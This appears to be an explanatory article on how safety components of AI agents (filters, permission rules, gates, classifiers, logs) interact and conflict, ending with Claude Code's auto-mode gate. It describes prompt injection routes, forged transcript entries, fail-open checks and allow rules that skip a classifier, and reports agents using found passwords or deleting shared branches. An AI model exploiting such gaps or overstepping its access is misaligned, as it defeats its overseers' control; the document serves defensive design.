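# How the control components of a layered AI system interact and conflict

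## The control components of an AI agent and how they divide the work

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can answer questions and also take actions, such as searching a mailbox, changing a file, querying a database or sending a message. The model can misinterpret its task, and the text it reads may contain instructions planted by an outsider, so companies add separate control components. Different components scan text, apply fixed rules, hold actions until a person approves them, or record what happened. Even when each component works as specified, the system as a whole can still allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. Engineers had the same problem with telephone exchanges decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from that work.

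### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into text, so it cannot send an email. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, carries out such actions. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the loop between the two as follows. At step *k*, the harness assembles a text, the context *c_k*, and passes it to the model *M*, which returns a response *r_k = M(c_k)*. If the response contains a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next context, *c_(k+1)*. Otherwise, the response is the final answer and the loop ends.

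At each step of this loop, the model works from a single text that contains the user's request, the company's rules and whatever the tools have fetched. The model can affect the outside world only through the harness, so the harness is the natural place for checks. Because the result of one tool call shapes the next, a problem in one call can also affect later ones. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that the risk comes less from single tool calls than from how tools, data and context combine.

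For example, an office assistant might work for the employees of one company. It can read mail and files, send mail and run database commands, but it must not send anything to an outside address without approval. Doshi and colleagues describe a similar agent that resolves calendar clashes. When a user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's coworkers why, which reveals the appointment. This leak happens without an attacker or a faulty tool, and a rule about outside addresses would not have prevented it because the coworkers are inside the company.

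### Six components

Published systems use different names for their control components, but the same six jobs recur. Any component that checks something can break and return an error, so designers have to choose whether the action then goes ahead (*fail open*) or stops (*fail closed*).

| Component | Receives | Decides | Returns | Keeps | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Text on its way into or out of the model | Whether the text contains something unwanted, such as a planted instruction or a bank account number | The text unchanged, an edited text, a warning flag or a block | Its patterns or trained weights, usually nothing about earlier texts | What the agent will later do with the text |
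| Permission rule | The user, tool, resource and arguments of a tool call | Whether the company's policy permits this call | Allow, deny, ask a human, or not applicable | The policy, sometimes a count of earlier calls | Why the model proposed the call |
| Validator | An output, an argument or a claimed result | Whether it meets a stated requirement | Pass, or fail with a reason | Reference data, such as the layout of a database | Whether the requirement is the right one |
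| Gate | A proposed action and the verdicts on it | Whether to release, hold or stop the action | The action to the tool, or a refusal to the model | Actions on hold and approvals given | Anything that the verdicts leave out |
| Memory | Text from the current run and notes from earlier ones | What to keep, shorten or load again | Text for a later context | Summaries within a run, notes across runs | Which sentences other components will need |
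| Log | Events and verdicts from the other components | Only what to record | A record for a later reviewer | The whole record | Events that nothing reports to it |

Filters range from simple pattern lists to full language models, and one filter may contain both. The filter in SafeHarness, a system by Lin and colleagues, first strips hidden characters and comments from incoming text. It then looks for known attack phrases and passes suspicious text to a second model, which keeps the facts and removes the commands. It also tags each piece of text with its source and a trust level. The tags address a weakness that Lin and colleagues call context blindness, in which a filter outside the harness receives the next tool call but not the poisoned document that led to it.

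Permission rules are much simpler and faster. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a small control system for agents that run on a developer's own computer. Its rules allow reading inside the project folder, deny reading stored passwords and keys, and require confirmation before a deletion. The average decision took 0.198 milliseconds, too little delay to justify skipping the check. A database command can pass a permission rule and fail a validator, or the reverse, because the rule tests whether the user may run that kind of command, while the validator tests whether the command is well formed or the result is complete.

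The gate exists because some actions cannot be undone. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for enforcement at an agent's connections to the outside, distinguishes effects on stored state from effects on other parties. A gate can let the agent change a staging copy of a database and discard the copy later. An email cannot be undone once sent, so the gate has to hold the message or make the agent wait.

Memory stores text that returns to the model and shapes its later actions, while the log stores text for people who want to reconstruct events. Existing products blur this distinction. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents, and all three loaded a forged entry in the saved transcript as if the user had written it, so a record of past events became a source of instructions.

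### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee writes to the office assistant: "Send our outside accountant the list of last quarter's unpaid invoices."

1. The harness assembles the first context. Memory contributes a saved note with the name of the accountant's firm, and the input filter scans the request and passes it.
2. The model proposes a mail search for the accountant's address. A permission rule returns *allow*, because employees may search their own mail, and the gate releases the call. The filter scans the messages that come back before they enter the context, since people outside the company wrote some of them.
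3. The model proposes a database command. The permission rule allows commands that only read the invoice table. A validator confirms that the text contains one such command and that its dates cover the right quarter. The gate releases it, and the rows return.
4. The model drafts a message with the list attached and proposes to send it. The permission rule returns *ask a human*, because the address lies outside the company. The output filter finds no bank details and passes the text. The validator compares the attachment with the rows from step 3 and passes it too.
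5. The gate now has one *ask* and two passes. It holds the message and shows the employee the recipient, the text and the attachment. The employee approves, and the gate releases that message and no other.
6. The mail server confirms delivery. The log by now holds every proposed call, every verdict, the approval and the results. Memory saves a note that the accountant has received the list.

No single component enforced the company's rule. The permission rule detected the outside address, the gate held the message, the employee judged it, and the log kept the evidence. The employee's judgement depended on what the gate displayed. If the screen had shown the text without the attachment, the employee would have approved an attachment that nobody had looked at.

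If the action had been refused, *Kairos* would also require that the agent learn of the refusal, because otherwise the agent would continue as if the effect had taken place. Without that step, the office assistant would save a note about a delivery that never happened, and next month's run would start from that note.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker than a rule in software

The company could replace most of this with one instruction telling the agent never to send anything to an outside address without approval, but the model would read that instruction in the same context as the mail it is supposed to guard against. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this failure to keep commands apart from content first among the basic weaknesses of agents and calls it instruction boundary collapse. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues,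 2026) explains the consequence for design. If the check sits inside the model's context, one successful injection can compromise both the check and the action it protects.

Prompt rules can reduce unsafe behaviour. Lin and colleagues ran an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 through 200 benchmark tasks, both without interference and under five kinds of attack. In the simplest harness, without protection, the agent behaved unsafely in 51.18% of runs, excluding those that the judging model marked as failed. A safety policy in the prompt lowered the figure to 40.67%, and the complete SafeHarness system lowered it to 28.74%. Two outside defences, one of them a plain input and output filter, lowered it only to about 47%. The prompt policy also beat both defences in every other combination of harness and model setting they tried. The tools were simulated, and the team built its own versions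 of the competing defences, so the exact differences deserve little weight. Still, the result shows that an instruction can work better than an external check.

The prompt cannot guarantee compliance. Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success, so a lower average failure rate offers little assurance when medical records or customer data are at risk. Giving the written policy to a separate model does not remove the uncertainty either. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading general models and 5 specialised guard models on applying a policy supplied as text, and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depended on another.

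The standard for a stronger kind of rule is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how users with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It set three requirements for the enforcement point:

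- The mechanism must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

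Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Most of it ran in a state that suspended the hardware's memory checks, so the checks did not always run. The operating system itself could not serve as the enforcement point either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

Li and colleagues conclude that a rule in the prompt meets none of the three requirements. The model can produce a tool call that the rule forbids, other text in the context can override the rule, and nobody can test a model's response to every possible text. Software does not automatically meet the requirements either. In the three coding agents they examined, the access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused still went through on the command line. The office assistant could have the same problem,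 because some database servers can send mail themselves and a rule attached only to the mail tool would not stop them.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the "always invoked" requirement to agents by having every tool call and every attempt to read untrusted material pass through the monitor, which approves or rejects these requests one at a time. A harness that runs several tool calls in parallel must therefore put them in order first. The monitor must also approve reading untrusted text before it enters the context, so control has to begin with incoming messages rather than outgoing ones.

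A software rule can test only what the tool call and its labels express. It can easily check whether an address belongs to the company, but not whether a paragraph reveals something private, unless somebody has marked the underlying data. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools deliver such marks with their results, but acknowledge that the marks are hard to obtain. Until tools provide them, a design will usually need fixed rules for firm boundaries and models for questions of meaning, even though a large model cannot meet Anderson's third requirement.

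### Two ways to draw the boundaries

The six components are functions, and designers group them differently. SafeHarness has one layer for each phase of a turn of the loop: Inform for incoming text, Verify for the proposed decision, Constrain for tool execution, and Correct for the resulting state. Zou and colleagues modeled AgentKernel on the services of an operating system. It has four "pillars" (Identity, Perception, Cognition and Execution), and the agent reaches the model, the tools and the storage only through three narrow interfaces.

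| Job | SafeHarness | AgentKernel |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Inform | Perception, in four stages from source labels to a detector for attacks spread over several messages |
| Permission rule | Constrain, with five risk levels for tools and permits that expire | Identity sets the upper limit, Execution applies it |
| Validator | Verify, with rules first and a judging model for unclear cases | Execution, before the action (does it fit the user's goal?) and after it (does the record match the plan?) |
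| Gate | The loop itself, which blocks a call after a failed check | The three interfaces, plus limits that the computer's own operating system enforces |
| Memory | Shared by all four layers and part of none | A pillar of its own, Cognition |
| Log | A safety record that the loop returns with its result | A signed record of every tool call |
| Human approval | No step in the published loop | Optional, when the model-based check calls for it |

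The last row matters for the office assistant because its rule on outside mail requires a person's approval. When a verdict is uncertain, SafeHarness has a model analyze the case more deeply, then blocks or releases it. The company would have to add the approval step and choose where it goes in the loop.

SafeHarness also deliberately connects its layers. A monitor computes the share of the last 20 actions that broke some constraint. When the share exceeds 0.3, every later action goes to the judging model, including those that the fast rules would have approved. Each unsafe verdict from the judging model also lowers, by one step, the highest risk level of tool that the agent may use. The first step removes destructive tools and the second removes network tools. If the company classes sending mail as a network action, two unsafe verdicts in quick succession would stop the office assistant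 from sending any mail, even internally, until a run of safe actions restores its access. An employee who knew only the permission rules would find it hard to explain why the assistant had stopped sending mail.

AgentKernel computes an agent's effective permissions as the intersection *S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx*, so an action is allowed only if it falls within the permissions set by the developer, the operator and the current context. Zou and colleagues also state as a design principle that the compromise of one pillar does not cascade to the others. Yet their own security analysis describes how a failure could spread: if Identity goes wrong, Perception assigns the wrong level of trust, Cognition may then label stored text wrongly, and Execution may permit too much. They reply that each pillar checks the claims it receives from the one before. This is a sensible aim, but they support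 it with a design and an argument, not measurements. Lin and colleagues make a comparable claim, that their four layers leave no stage of the loop unprotected, but covering every stage does not settle what happens when the layers act on the same request.

### Interaction and conflict

Telephone companies faced that question first. From the 1960s on, computer-controlled switches let them sell extra functions such as call forwarding, which engineers called features. According to *About Feature Interaction*, the field has recognised feature interaction as an important problem since the early 1980s. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) gives the standard example of call forwarding and call waiting, which each work when tested alone. When a second call reaches a busy line, call forwarding should send it elsewhere and call waiting should announce it to the person on the phone, but the system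 cannot sensibly do both.

Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining the whole system's behavior. Zave insists that some interactions are good and complains that most of the literature treats them all as faults. Interactions between an agent's components can also be good. For example, the office assistant's gate is useful only because the permission rule's verdict changes what the gate does.

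*Interaction* can therefore keep this neutral sense, in which one control component changes the behaviour or effect of another. A *conflict* is a combination in which each component meets its own specification but the system breaks one of its requirements. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, express the core of this as *F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ R₁ ∧ R₂*, meaning that features *F₁* and *F₂* together do not satisfy both of their requirements, *R₁* and *R₂*. In their example, a drone carries a donor organ. One feature steers it towards the hospital, another orders a landing when the battery runs low, and turbulence activates both at once. Chu and colleagues split the problem into detecting such conflicts and resolving them.

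*VEPA* (2026), a paper on agents, uses a narrower definition, in which two rules conflict if they assert opposite decisions on at least one common event. Software can easily check for such conflicts, and they do occur. AgentWall returned the expected verdict in 13 of 14 tests. In the other, a command to delete a temporary folder should have gone to the user for approval, but a rule against wiping the whole disk also matched the command and denied it first. The definition excludes failures in which no two verdicts disagree, and the telephone cases include many of these. In an example from *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014), a do-not-disturb feature placed before a call log stops the call before the log can record it. In the reverse order, both features work. Zave describes a subscriber who blocks calls from one person. A forwarded call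 from that person still gets through, because the forwarding feature has replaced the caller's number with its own.

Email features also interfere with one another. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) used an email system whose 10 features produced 27 interactions. In one of Zave's cases, a man corresponds anonymously through a forwarding service, but his automatic holiday reply goes out from his real address and reveals his identity. Both features worked as intended, and the only thing missing was a requirement that covered the two together.

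Direct evidence on agents is more recent. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) shows by experiment that changes to different harness components can produce unsafe behaviour together even when each is acceptable on its own. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, while real failures cross several. Ordinary testing may therefore miss these unsafe combinations.

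Conflicts between control components fall into five kinds. Shared misses and gaps are conflicts in a slightly loose sense, because they can occur without one component interfering with another. Like the other kinds, they become apparent only when someone asks what the whole system was supposed to prevent.

- **Contradictory verdicts:** two components return opposite answers on the same action, as when a permission rule allows a message to a known supplier and a filter blocks it for containing an account number.
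- **Wrong order or timing:** a sound check runs at the wrong moment, as when the filter scans a draft and the agent adds an attachment afterwards.
- **Shared misses:** several checks let the same harmful action through because they have the same weakness, as when two filters trained on similar examples both pass an instruction hidden in an unusual format.
- **Removal of what another component needs:** one component deletes or alters information on which another relies, as when memory shortens a long conversation and drops the employee's remark that a certain file is confidential.
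- **A gap that each component leaves to another:** every component treats a case as someone else's job, as when the permission rule accepts an internal mailing list by its address and leaves the membership to the mail server, which delivers to an outside member on the assumption that the assistant has obtained approval.

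## Combining verdicts that disagree

Contradictory verdicts are the easiest conflict to notice because they reach the gate together. Suppose a member of the contracts team asks the office assistant to email a draft settlement to an outside lawyer. A role rule returns *allow*, because contracts staff may write to the company's law firm. A recipient rule returns *ask*, because the address is outside the company. The content filter returns *deny*, because the draft contains a bank account number. All three components worked as intended, but the gate can take only one action, so it needs a precedence rule to turn their verdicts into one decision.

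### The main precedence rules

Much of the vocabulary comes from XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, a standard for access control in ordinary business software published by the industry body OASIS. An XACML engine returns one of four decisions: *Permit*, *Deny*, *NotApplicable* (no rule covers the request) or *Indeterminate* (the engine could not reach an answer, for instance because a rule contains a syntax error). The standard has no decision for *ask*. A policy author can come close by attaching an *obligation* to a permit, which requires the enforcing software to carry out a duty such as obtaining approval. OASIS is still developing the model, and its February draft, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), detaches it from the XML format.

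In XACML, the policy author sets the precedence rule by choosing a *combining algorithm*. Under deny-overrides, any denial produces a denial. Under permit-overrides, any permit produces a permit. If there is no permit, any error produces an error, and a denial counts only if there is neither, according to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a page of vendor documentation. Under first-applicable, the engine checks the rules in their listed order and stops at the first match, according to WSO2's *Introduction to XACML 3.0 Policies*. Only-one-applicable returns an error instead of choosing when more than one policy covers the request. The standard has no algorithm under which the most specific rule takes precedence, although people rely on that idea in everyday speech ("no visitors, except my sister").

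Two newer systems differ in whether they have a built-in precedence rule. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has one. It denies a request if any *forbid* policy matches, allows it if only *permit* policies match, and denies it if no policy matches. AWS also uses Cedar to control agents, and its *Understanding Cedar policies* says that a condition can test the parameters of a tool call. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, has no built-in rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that *allow* and *deny* are ordinary names in its language, so the policy author has to write a line stating which one prevails. In one of its examples, three teams write separate policies, and the combined policy allows a request only if all three do.

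For the message to the lawyer, these rules produce every possible result.

| Precedence rule | Decision | Does the order of the rules matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny wins (deny over ask over allow) | Deny | No |
| Permit wins (allow over ask over deny) | Allow, without approval | No |
| First applicable, role rule listed first | Allow, without approval | Yes |
| First applicable, recipient rule listed first | Ask | Yes |
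| First applicable, filter listed first | Deny | Yes |
| Most specific rule wins | Allow, if the role rule counts as the narrowest because it names both sender and recipient | Only when two rules are equally specific |
| Only one rule may apply | Error | No |
| All rules must allow | Deny | No |

The entry for the most specific rule depends on an assumption about which kind of narrowness counts as more specific. The role rule applies to a narrow set of people and the filter's verdict applies to a narrow range of content, and specificity alone doesn't rank one above the other.

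If *deny* always wins, which seems cautious, the employee in this example never sees an approval screen. The employee might have known that the lawyer needs the account number for the settlement, or might have removed it. Ranking *ask* above *deny* would let the employee make that decision, but a hurried employee could then approve what the filter had caught. A company could instead mark some denials as final and others as open to approval, but the filter would then have to return a reason with its verdict.

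### Which rules give the same answer in any order

If each verdict is a number, with 0 for *allow*, 1 for *ask* and 2 for *deny*, the deny-wins decision is the maximum, *d = max(v₁, …, vₙ)*, and the permit-wins decision is the minimum. The maximum depends only on which verdicts are present, so the order of evaluation doesn't affect it, and neither does grouping as long as the same rule applies throughout. XACML, however, lets authors nest policies and choose a different combining rule at each level. If deny wins within each department's policy but permit wins between departments, an *allow* from the sales department's policy overrides a *deny* from the legal department's.

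AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that AWS engineers used automated reasoning to prove that the order of Cedar policies does not affect the decision. Conditions in a Cedar policy cannot change stored data, so the engine can also evaluate them in parallel. The proof covers the combining step but not how the application selects policies when it cannot pass all of them to the engine.

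First-applicable depends on order by design, which can be useful. Open Policy Agent's *Orderly versus Disorderly Policies* describes an administrator who must suddenly block all requests to a finance system. With an ordered list, the administrator only has to add one line at the top, whereas in an unordered policy where allow wins, they would have to find and disable every conflicting permission. An unordered policy where deny wins would also need only one added denial. Ordered lists cause more trouble when several people write policy, because whoever's list comes first wins every disagreement, and nobody can see those disagreements without extra tools.

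The order in which an engine evaluates rules can change the duties attached to a decision even when it doesn't change the decision itself. In XACML, a rule that the engine never evaluates contributes no obligations. Suppose the company expresses *ask* as a permit with a duty to obtain approval, and combines its rules by permit-overrides. If the engine evaluates the role rule first, it already has a permit and may stop, in which case the approval duty never reaches the gate. If it evaluates the recipient rule first, the decision is still *Permit*, but the message waits for approval. A contributor to an OASIS mailing list calls the plain algorithms "vague about the order", and the standard recommends an ordered variant wherever such differences are unacceptable.

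### Priority and specificity in agent designs

Several recent agent designs use some form of "deny wins". AgentKernel's intersection of permissions has this effect, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common policy layer for company agents and ranks its three effects as Deny > Approve > Allow. *Approve* suspends the action until a person in a named role agrees. The engine considers all matching statements together and denies a request that matches none.

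Other systems are less orderly. Baracaldo's September 2026 survey of policy enforcement, *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes multi-agent systems that settle disagreements by voting or pass them to a language model. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit turns the user's request into a vector and selects the policy with the nearest vector, so the wording of a request can determine which policy applies. According to the survey, Google's platform for deploying agents has no default way to manage conflicts between policies.

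UPA adds priority and specificity to its ranking, but the paper gives two different ranking rules. Its formal section compares priority first, then effect, then specificity, then version. Its section on the policy language starts with effect, leaves priority out, and uses specificity only between statements with the same effect. Suppose the company gives the role rule a high priority and the filter's denial a low one. The gate releases the message to the lawyer under the formal section and blocks it under the language section, so two teams could implement the paper faithfully and build gates that behave differently. The language section may be closer to the intended behaviour, because the paper's definition of a policy statement has no priority field.

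Specificity and effect can also conflict. Raghav and colleagues write that more specific constraints take precedence over broader wildcard policies, but under their ranking of effects, a denial beats an allow however specific the allow is. A narrow permission for one law firm therefore can't override a general ban on outside mail, as it would if specificity alone decided. When priorities are equal, specificity can never change the decision, because the engine compares effects first and only statements with the same effect remain. Specificity could still determine which of two approvers has to agree, but even that is uncertain, because Raghav and colleagues describe adding up the obligations of all matching statements in one passage and selecting the most specific statement in another.

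People tend to write exceptions as narrow permissions, but these can't override a prohibition in a system where deny wins. Cedar lets policy writers put the exception inside the prohibition instead. Its documentation gives a policy that forbids users to view private photos *unless* they own them. The company could likewise forbid outside mail unless the recipient belongs to the law firm. Deny still wins, but whoever grants an exception now needs the right to edit the prohibition.

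### When a check breaks

A gate whose check has broken can fail open or fail closed. OpenAI's Guardrails library, which wraps calls to a language model in configurable checks, blocks by default when a check detects a violation, as OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains. When a check fails to run, for example because the configuration names an invalid model, the library by default returns `tripwire_triggered=False` and continues, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. A check that ran and found nothing returns the same value, so a filter with a misspelt model name could pass every message, and no one could detect the fault from its verdicts alone. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe", although security engineers would usually call it failing open. A stricter "Fail-Secure" setting raises an exception instead.

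The main argument for failing open is availability. Cedar's designers considered denying every request whenever any policy produces an error. They rejected the idea because an application that works well with 100 policies might deny everything when the 101st contains a mistake. Cedar instead skips the faulty policy and lists the error next to the decision, so the application can override the decision.

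Skipping a policy that fails is riskier when the policy is a prohibition. A failed forbid policy no longer blocks anything, and this may go unnoticed, whereas someone who loses access because a permit policy failed will probably complain. The blog One Cloud Please describes one policy that permits everything and another that forbids requests from outside an administrators' network. If a request carries no network information, a forbid policy that reads this information without first checking that it is present produces an error, Cedar skips the policy, and the request goes through. The blog recommends adding that check and suggests that developers consider overriding an *allow* when the response lists errors.

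Failing closed avoids this. It matters most where an outsider can influence the input, because anyone who can crash a check that fails open can disable it. An access-control library documented on cljdoc fails closed by denying a request when it cannot find the policy, and it records the missing policy as the cause in the audit record. But one faulty component can then stop all work, which gives staff a reason to disable it.

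Internally, an XACML engine labels each error by what the failed rule could have returned: *Indeterminate{D}* if it could only have denied, *Indeterminate{P}* if it could only have permitted, and *Indeterminate{DP}* if either was possible. Under deny wins, the engine can go on with the other verdicts if the broken rule could only have permitted. But a broken content filter might have denied the request. The engine removes these labels from its final answer, so the gate receives a plain *Indeterminate* and cannot tell which kind of error occurred.

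If the filter breaks when checking the message to the lawyer, the only verdicts left are *allow* and *ask*. If the filter fails open, the employee sees the normal approval screen and may assume that the filter found nothing. If it fails closed, the message isn't sent. A reasonable compromise is to turn the error into an *ask* that names the broken check, at least for irreversible actions, and to let the agent keep reading internal files in the meantime.

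Some failures do not produce an error. When an XACML rule tests information that is missing from the request, the rule normally fails to match. For example, a rule that denies confidential messages returns *NotApplicable* if nobody labelled the message. The rule's author can prevent this by marking the information as mandatory. The engine then returns an error if the information is missing. The error may name the missing item, and the calling software can supply it and resend the request.

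### Alternatives to a strict ranking

Research on feature interaction offers other ways to settle a conflict, partly because a car or a drone cannot simply refuse to act. Chu and colleagues describe the usual rankings as "winner-takes-all" because the system carries out one feature's action and discards the rest, even if the other features also protect something important.

*Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) keeps a ranking but makes it less rigid. In its automated home, every device has a *coordinator* that stores the setting each feature currently requests, in order of priority. A feature can send the value *dontCare* to withdraw its request and let lower-priority features take effect. At night, the lowest-priority feature keeps the front door locked. When a resident unlocks the door from a panel, the highest-priority feature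 keeps it unlocked for one minute and then withdraws its request, so the door locks again. For a device with a range of settings, such as a dimmer, the coordinator works down the list, keeps each constraint that is consistent with those above it, and ignores the others.

An agent's gate could treat numerical limits this way. If a security rule allows at most 20 outgoing messages an hour and a cost rule allows at most 5, the rules are consistent and the limit is 5. The method is less well suited to sending the messages, because a later command cannot recall an email the way it can relock a door. Zave and colleagues restrict the method to devices that can adopt a new setting at any time, and exclude commands that start an action that takes time to complete.

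Chu and colleagues also describe earlier work that resolves a conflict over one variable by choosing the safest value. This requires agreement on which value is safest, which is often possible for a vehicle's speed but harder for messages. Blocking a message seems safest, but failing to send it can cause harm. In Baracaldo's example, one policy bars an agent from sending email, while another requires a message to an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm.

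Chu and colleagues propose temporarily weakening the conflicting requirements. Their organ-delivery drone normally has to land when its battery falls below 10%. To complete the delivery, the system could lower that threshold to 5%, or to 8% while flying the drone more slowly. The operator sets a limit on how far each requirement can be weakened.

The method uses Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, to measure how far a requirement is weakened. It assigns each requirement a *robustness*, the margin by which the system meets or misses it. A drone at 10 metres meets a minimum altitude of 5 metres with a margin of 5. If three successive readings are 6, 3 and 5.5 metres, the margin for the whole period is −2, because the worst reading determines it. A requirement *f(s(t)) > 0*, where *s(t)* is the state of the drone at time *t*, can be weakened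 to *f(s(t)) + i > 0* for any *i* from 0 up to a set maximum *p*. An optimiser searches for the smallest changes that remove the conflict. In simulations with four drone features, the method resolved conflicts while the features still met their weakened requirements.

Little of this helps with the lawyer's email, because the draft either contains the account number or it does not, so the filter's requirement cannot be partly relaxed. Rate limits, spending caps and waiting times can be. But unlike turbulence, someone who plants instructions in a document might deliberately create the exact conflict that makes a gate relax its limits. The company should therefore not let any limit loosen beyond a level it could accept permanently.

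### Components that rewrite the same text

Ranking verdicts assumes that every component judges the same action, which is no longer true once a component changes the action. Suppose a filter redacts an account number from a draft addressed to a lawyer, while another component must ensure that the lawyer receives an exact copy, because the draft may serve as evidence. No version of the text can meet both requirements. If the exact-copy check runs before the redaction, both components return *allow* and the ranking doesn't reveal the conflict, but the lawyer receives a different text from the one checked. If the check runs after the redaction, it fails.

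Bauer, Ligatti and Walker worked on this problem for ordinary programs in the early 2000s. *A Calculus for Composing Security Policies* (2002) covers monitors that run beside an untrusted program and either stop it or change its sequence of actions. It provides operators for combining policies by "and" and "or". If the monitors can only allow or deny an action, "and" means that a single denial blocks it. Monitors that change actions are harder to combine, because each can alter what the other has already accepted. *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors* addresses this with a check that the combined monitors do not interfere with one another.

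In Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's later system, described in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (2005), each policy has query methods that suggest how to handle an action, and separate methods that update the policy's records as the system follows its suggestions. A combining policy can therefore collect and compare suggestions before anything changes. An agent's gate with the same structure could detect that the filter would replace the text and the other component would keep it. It still could not work out which text to send, because ranking suggestions by severity does not choose between two versions of a document.

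UPA runs its redaction plugins in sequence, each on the previous one's output. A plugin's result includes whether it succeeded and whether it changed anything, but has no field for indicating that the text must stay unchanged. The sequence always produces a text, even if that text no longer serves its purpose. For the lawyer's draft, the company would have to change the request itself, perhaps by emailing the redacted version and delivering the exact copy through a protected channel.

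### A probabilistic filter against a fixed rule

The verdicts on the lawyer's email also differ in reliability. The role rule and the recipient rule give the same answer to the same request every time. A content filter that uses a language model produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In an example from Raghav and colleagues, the policy denies a request when a model's score for planted instructions or similar attacks reaches 0.80. A score of 0.81 then has the same effect as a fixed prohibition, while 0.79 has no effect. Raghav and colleagues describe UPA's evaluation as deterministic only when such models return identical outputs. If the model scores the same message 0.78 one day and 0.83 the next, the gate will make different decisions.

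Baracaldo reviews fixed rankings, similarity matching, voting and arbitration by a language model, and concludes that none provides formal guarantees when a soft content policy (enforced using a statistical model) conflicts with a hard access rule (enforced deterministically).

Under deny wins, the gate allows an action only if both the fixed rules and the filter allow it, so even a deceived filter cannot release a message that a fixed rule denies. But deny wins does not guarantee that the system will take an action that a fixed rule *requires*. A false alarm from the filter can stop the message to the emergency contact, and each additional filter adds its own false alarms. If the company lets the fixed rule override the filter, the emergency message gets through, but the filter can then no longer block any message that the rule covers.

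Hospitals handle a similar conflict with what Baracaldo calls break-the-glass policies, which let an emergency doctor open a patient's chart that the normal rules would keep closed. The doctor recognises the emergency at the bedside, whereas an agent would have to recognise it from the text of a conversation, which is again a probabilistic judgement.

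## Permission rules, a model classifier and human approval in one gate

The coding agent Claude Code is a well-documented case of a gate that combines fixed rules, a probabilistic model and human approval. The agent edits files and runs shell commands, lines of text that start programs on the developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer before taking most of these actions. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The common alternative to manual mode was to turn the checks off.

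*Auto mode* replaces most of the questions with a second language model, the *classifier*, which allows or blocks each action it receives. Anthropic tuned it for two kinds of error that can occur without an attacker. An overeager agent goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a password it found. A mistaken agent believes that a shared resource is its own. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server.

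### The path of an action

Suppose a developer writes "cancel my old test jobs", and the agent proposes a command that cancels three jobs on a shared computing cluster. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, gives a fixed order in which the first matching step decides:

1. **Permission rules.** A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule shows it to the developer even in auto mode, and an allow rule releases it.
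2. **Reading and project edits.** Claude Code releases most actions that only read, and most edits to files inside the project folder. Routine edits then don't have to wait for the classifier, and the developer can review them in version control, the software that records changes to the project.
3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a one-word answer under an instruction to err towards blocking. If that answer is "block", the second stage receives the same material and reasons step by step before it decides.
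4. **The response.** After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

The command that cancels the jobs matches no rule and is not a file edit, so it reaches the classifier.

To protect the gate itself, an edit to Claude Code's own settings normally goes to the classifier even if an allow rule matches. Commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting the home folder or the whole disk go to the developer instead. If the developer doesn't respond in the terminal within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command.

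The classifier has its own order of precedence, described in Anthropic's configuration reference. Hard denials apply whatever the user has said. A listed exception or a user message that specifically describes the action can override a soft denial. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. The gate for the lawyer's email did not distinguish final denials from denials open to approval. A developer's own exception can override a soft denial set by the company, so Anthropic directs companies to put absolute prohibitions in deny rules, which run before the classifier.

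### Allow rules that would skip the classifier

The central conflict comes from allow rules that users wrote for manual mode. A developer tired of confirming every Python script could allow all commands that start Python. Since a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs, this rule permits almost anything the developer's account can do. If the rule stayed active in auto mode, it would match at step 1, so the classifier would never check the commands most capable of causing damage. The gate would show no conflict, because only the rule would have produced a decision.

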